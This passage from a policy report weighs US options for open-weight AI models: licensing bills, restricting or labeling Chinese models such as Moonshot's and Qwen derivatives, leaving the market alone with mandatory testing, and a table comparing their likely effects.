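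Congress could turn the companies' choice into law. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which opposes such bills, members have repeatedly introduced legislation that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release and make it a crime to upload or even download an unlicensed one. Several states have instead tried to make frontier developers liable for what others do with their models, often with exceptions for cheap or small ones. Under those exceptions, an open developer's legal risk would jump just as its models became competitive. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a gentler, tiered system, in which developers could publish more capable models once they had shown that doing so was safe. These measures would bind American developers but not the Chinese company Moonshot.

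### Restricting or labeling Chinese models

The two House committees made 12 recommendations in their November report, under five headings:

- **Build the American Alternative.** The committees want a national initiative for open-weight models.
- **Know What Is Running.** Businesses should be able to find out which models are inside the products they use.
- **Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses.** This group takes up about five pages, compared with about one for building American models.
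- **Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction.** This concerns Chinese companies' distillation of American models.
- **Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies.** The committees want lasting rules that other countries would support.

In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the committees propose keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing them systematically, and setting a standard for recording where models come from. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product. These measures stop well short of a general ban, so DoorDash could keep using its Chinese models for ordinary business.

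Labels are the easiest part to defend. A bill of materials would have shown the first buyers of Cursor's Composer 2 that it was built on a Moonshot model. But labeling would be hard to enforce. Just Security counts more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and a seller may not know which one its supplier used.

Reuters also reported in November that the administration was considering making companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. The aim was to discourage that use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Such a requirement would work by embarrassing companies rather than by telling customers what is in a product. It would also discourage a company whose private copy of Qwen sends no data to China.

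Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to save money up front. That is a reasonable argument for regulating power stations, since customers would suffer from a failure the utility hadn't paid to prevent, but it doesn't show that Chinese models are less secure. The committees say such models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations can't detect. If so, testing can't show that they are safe, and the case for excluding them depends on who made them. Brookings finds little or no evidence behind most claims that these models threaten national security. GLM-5.2's mixed results in CAISI's hijacking tests don't fully support either side.

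A wider ban would have drawbacks at home. Brookings compares it with U.S. tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised American prices and reduced innovation while Chinese carmakers won markets elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because customs officers can't stop a model from being downloaded. In *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, says losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers can study the inner workings of an open-weight model, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't let them do with their best models.

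Amodei also opposes such a ban, even though it would remove some of Anthropic's competitors. He argues that those most likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses, and that the Chinese military could use an unpublished model.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which passed a House subcommittee on September 1, would give Congress a milder option. It would require the Commerce Department to look for barriers to using American open models and publicly compare those models with Chinese ones on cost, performance, adoption and risk, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). Congress could use the comparisons to judge whether the benefits of the stronger measures outweigh their drawbacks.

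### Leaving the market alone

R Street and much of the software industry would let businesses choose their own models and manage the risks through testing and better security. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that on December 2 the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models because they lower costs in many industries. The group's members are likely to benefit from cheaper models, but so are their customers. Another advantage of this policy is that Washington could restrict a model later if evidence of harm appeared, though that wouldn't remove copies already in use.

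Testing can't address the risks of open models while the government's framework leaves them out. Anthropic and OpenAI both want to make testing mandatory. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI examine the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that this would favor large, well-funded companies. David Sacks, a White House adviser who supports open models, has warned of regulatory capture, in which companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. This would protect small developers only until their models became capable enough to require testing.

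Chinese developers are the larger difficulty. American law can't require Moonshot to submit a model for testing before it posts the weights in China, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks Beijing might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons because that would be in China's interest too. Without such cooperation, American evaluators couldn't test a Chinese model until they had access to it. They may sometimes get a short warning before the weights are released, as with K3, whose weights came out eleven days after its launch.

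### How the policies compare

The four policies can be combined. The House committees want to support American open models and restrict Chinese ones, and Amodei combines closed models with mandatory testing for everyone. The table gives the likely effect of each policy alone.

| Policy | China's lag | Misuse | Dependence on Chinese models | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish strong American open-weight models | Little change if they only match Chinese ones; shorter if they are better | Rises if a release is the first with a dangerous skill | Falls if businesses switch | Gains strong American models to study |
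| Keep the most capable models closed | Denies China American weights, but not distillation through APIs | Delayed until another developer publishes the same skill | Rises among users who need open weights | Outsiders can't examine the best models |
| Restrict or label Chinese models | Almost none | Almost none, since criminals can still download them | Falls in government and infrastructure; labels alone may do little | Suffers if rules reach universities |
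| Leave the market alone, with testing and better security | No direct effect | Depends on how quickly organizations fix known flaws | Continues until better alternatives appear | Keeps access to models from both countries |

The entries on dependence have the least evidence. The popularity of gpt-oss shows that people will adopt a good American open-weight model, but not that they then stop using Qwen. Nobody has published a study of whether labels change what companies buy. Papers show that scientists use Chinese models widely, but not how much worse their research would be with American ones.

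Ergo could provide some of the missing evidence. It is the first American open-weight model in months to come close to the best Chinese ones, and it was released without a ban or a federal program. The case for restrictions will weaken if companies such as DoorDash start replacing Chinese models with it. If they keep the Chinese models, it will matter why. A federal computing program could help make American models cheaper or better, but it could not shorten the six months a company may need to rebuild its system.
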